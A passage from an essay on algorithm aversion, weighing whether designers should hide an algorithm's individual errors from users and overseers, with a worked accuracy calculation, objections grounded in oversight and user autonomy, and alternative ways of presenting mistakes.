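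The argument is strongest when someone other than the person deciding would be harmed. A patient whose doctor rejects a better diagnostic program is worse off, and had no say in what the doctor's screen showed. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, warn that public agencies that want to use algorithms might face serious public resistance, so the losses could be large. A designer can also hide individual mistakes without lying, because an average error is a true statement about all of them. You and colleagues found that a summary of errors did not weaken people's preference for an algorithm's advice, while a more detailed record did.

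The main objection is that overseers need to see mistakes in order to catch the next ones. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and the people who might use it are right 80% of the time. If 80% of them use it when its mistakes are hidden and 60% do when they are visible, hiding the mistakes raises overall accuracy from 86% to 88%. But suppose that people who have seen the mistakes can also correct a share *x* of the new ones, without spoiling any right answers. Accuracy with visible mistakes is then

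0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1*x*) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86 + 0.06*x*,

which overtakes 88% once they correct more than a third. Whether concealment pays depends on how many people the mistakes would drive away and on how much the rest would learn from them.

The evidence on both points is mixed. The drop in use varied widely across the original aversion studies, and people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues underreacted to an AI's results. On the other side, Sele and Chugunova's participants did not correct the largest errors, though they never saw outcomes they could have learned from. The case for showing only a summary is stronger for fully automatic decisions, where nobody checks individual answers and *x* is zero. An overseer whose job is to find mistakes needs to see examples of them.

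Another objection is that people are entitled to judge for themselves. A summary may be accurate and still leave out what matters most to a particular user, such as that all of a loan program's recorded mistakes involved women. A designer who hides this because he thinks users would overreact is substituting his judgment for theirs, and if he works for the supplier, he profits when they use the program more. Concealment would also make it harder for users to discover that a machine had got worse after an update.

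Designers can prevent an overreaction to the machine's mistakes without hiding them. They can put the average error first, next to the human baseline, and keep the individual mistakes one click away, grouped by kind of case. They can also show how a person did on the cases the machine got wrong, so that a shock nobody could have forecast doesn't look like a fault in the machine. Or they can let people adjust the machine's answers, which in the student-forecasting experiment more than doubled the share who accepted a model they knew to be imperfect. Given these alternatives, anyone who wants to withhold the mistakes altogether should have to show why that is necessary.
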